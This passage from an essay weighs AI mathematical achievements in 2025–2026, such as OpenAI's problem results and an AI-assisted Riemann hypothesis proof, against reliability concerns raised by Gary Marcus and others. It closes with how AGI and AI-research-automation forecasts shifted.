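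There may well be a limit further out. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. By its own account, it fully solved 63 percent of those, or about 6 percent of the full list. Nobody outside the company can tell whether ten times the budget would have solved many more. Costs elsewhere varied widely. OpenAI had put the price of ten earlier results at under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that it gave no figure for what it had spent on problems that yielded no result.

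Few later results have been published on the puzzles themselves. The best is still the million-move solution to a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi from November 2025. That result and Pushkin and Abbé's best Checker Jumping scores came from systems that used many model calls with voting, not from one model writing out a solution. Among single models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Claude at River Crossing but still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. Nobody appears to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 answering in a single response without tools, so it is unclear how far the original threshold has moved.

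### Where models remain unreliable

The October release also contains evidence for the skeptics. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, together about one result in 22. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for frontier mathematics, and human authors often issue corrections too. But 58 percent of the results came without a complete Lean certificate, so readers have to find any errors in those proofs unaided. OpenAI also published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems. It is impossible to tell how many false proofs the model produced on problems left out of the release.

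Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results like the unit distance proof an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. That description is right, because one success shows that such contributions are possible. But Marcus's complaint was about how often they happen, which one success can't show.

Google DeepMind introduced a test of that kind in November 2026. Humanity's First Exam checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when someone asks again or changes the wording slightly, and top models still have trouble with it, according to Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*. A model that is right 95 percent of the time would do very well on an ordinary exam, but if its errors were independent, it would get the same question right ten times in a row only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10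 ≈ 0.60). The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Using easy questions is sensible because a model may fail an expert's question only for lack of some piece of knowledge, which is a weaker excuse for answering an easy question inconsistently.

In an odder example from Mowshowitz, someone asked Claude how likely it was that an effort like Alpöge's would prove the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. Claude put the chance at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". The low estimate is forgivable, since most people would also have given one, but Claude was too confident in it. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was failing to consider why anyone would ask such a specific question unless the proof might already exist.

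A system can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still misjudge a question about it. Williams says models might keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding, and the mathematical results don't rule this out. Marcus's warning against giving a model a complex problem and trusting the outcome still holds, at least where no program or expert checks the answer.

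### Marcus after June 2025

Marcus drew attention again two months after the Apple study, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Many users were disappointed, and Sam Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. In a Fortune interview (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*), Marcus called the model "underwhelming", though he granted that it was not terrible. "GPT-5 was sold, basically, as AGI, and it just isn't," he said.

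He was right about that. But the disappointment was better evidence that OpenAI had oversold GPT-5 than that progress had reached a limit, because the underlying methods were still improving quickly. OpenAI's Olympiad model had already earned its gold medal when GPT-5 came out, and the unit distance result came nine months later.

Marcus (2026) was much warmer about the Riemann proof, writing "This is truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* But he gave several reasons not to read too much into it. As far as he could tell, AI could not have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years, and biology and business have nothing like it. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry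 Kasparov, which he described as brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". He also wrote that current AI "still isn't trustworthy enough" for many applications.

The point about human guidance is correct for the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's statement supports it. It doesn't apply to the unit distance problem or to most of the October results, where the model worked from a single prompt. Marcus also wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques in the proof. Alpöge's account of the theta lifts suggests there is at least one, though mathematicians will need a long time to extract the ideas from 17 million lines.

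I don't think the Deep Blue comparison works very well as a description of the machine.

Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the unit distance result came from a general-purpose model. The comparison fits the problems better than the systems, since the rules of chess determine who won and Lean can check whether a proof is valid. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

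Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, agrees with Marcus that success depends on checkable answers, but he reaches an alarming conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. He and Marcus disagree about how much of what matters can be checked. A contract negotiation can't be checked quickly, if at all. But a researcher who changes how a model trains can measure whether the new model scores better, so AI research is more like mathematics than Marcus's examples suggest.

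Marcus's claim about AGI has also become weaker. In June 2025 he thought the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI was remote. In November 2026 he argued that the Riemann proof does not mean AGI has arrived. That is true, but someone who expects AGI in 2028 could agree with it.

### What happened to AGI forecasts

No published AGI forecast appears to have changed because of the Apple study. Opinion did cool in the summer of 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, co-wrote an opinion piece in August saying it was uncertain how soon AGI could be achieved, and the political scientist Henry Farrell saw this as a retreat from Schmidt's earlier position. But Lichtenberg doesn't mention the Apple study, and attributes the change in mood mainly to GPT-5, a survey that found 95 percent of companies' AI pilots were failing, and worries about spending on data centers.

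That is roughly how a careful forecaster should have treated it, since the same results were likely with or without a lasting barrier. The forecasts that turned out badly wrong in the following year expected progress to be too slow. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams. A panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10 percent chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes the hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s as late as July and still around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many users there don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

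A forecast that got the date wrong for mathematics could still be right about AGI. How much the mathematics should shift an AGI forecast depends on whether the same abilities will carry over to other work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected people who understood the new ideas to find some eventually.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. His earlier caution had a different basis from Apple's puzzles. In an essay published days before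 the study, he had argued that the main obstacle was that models could not learn on the job as a human employee does.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast later that month, expects a longer wait. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20 percent chance that AI improving AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. He had given one reason for doubt on the same podcast in 2025, arguing that progress in AI depends on computing power for experiments as well as on clever researchers, so adding many artificial researchers would speed it up less than their number suggests.

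Mathematics can't settle that disagreement, because experiments matter less there than in any other field. A model attempting a proof needs only tokens and a way to check the result, and an attempt may cost a few hundred dollars. Testing a new training method on a frontier model can cost millions, however good the idea is.
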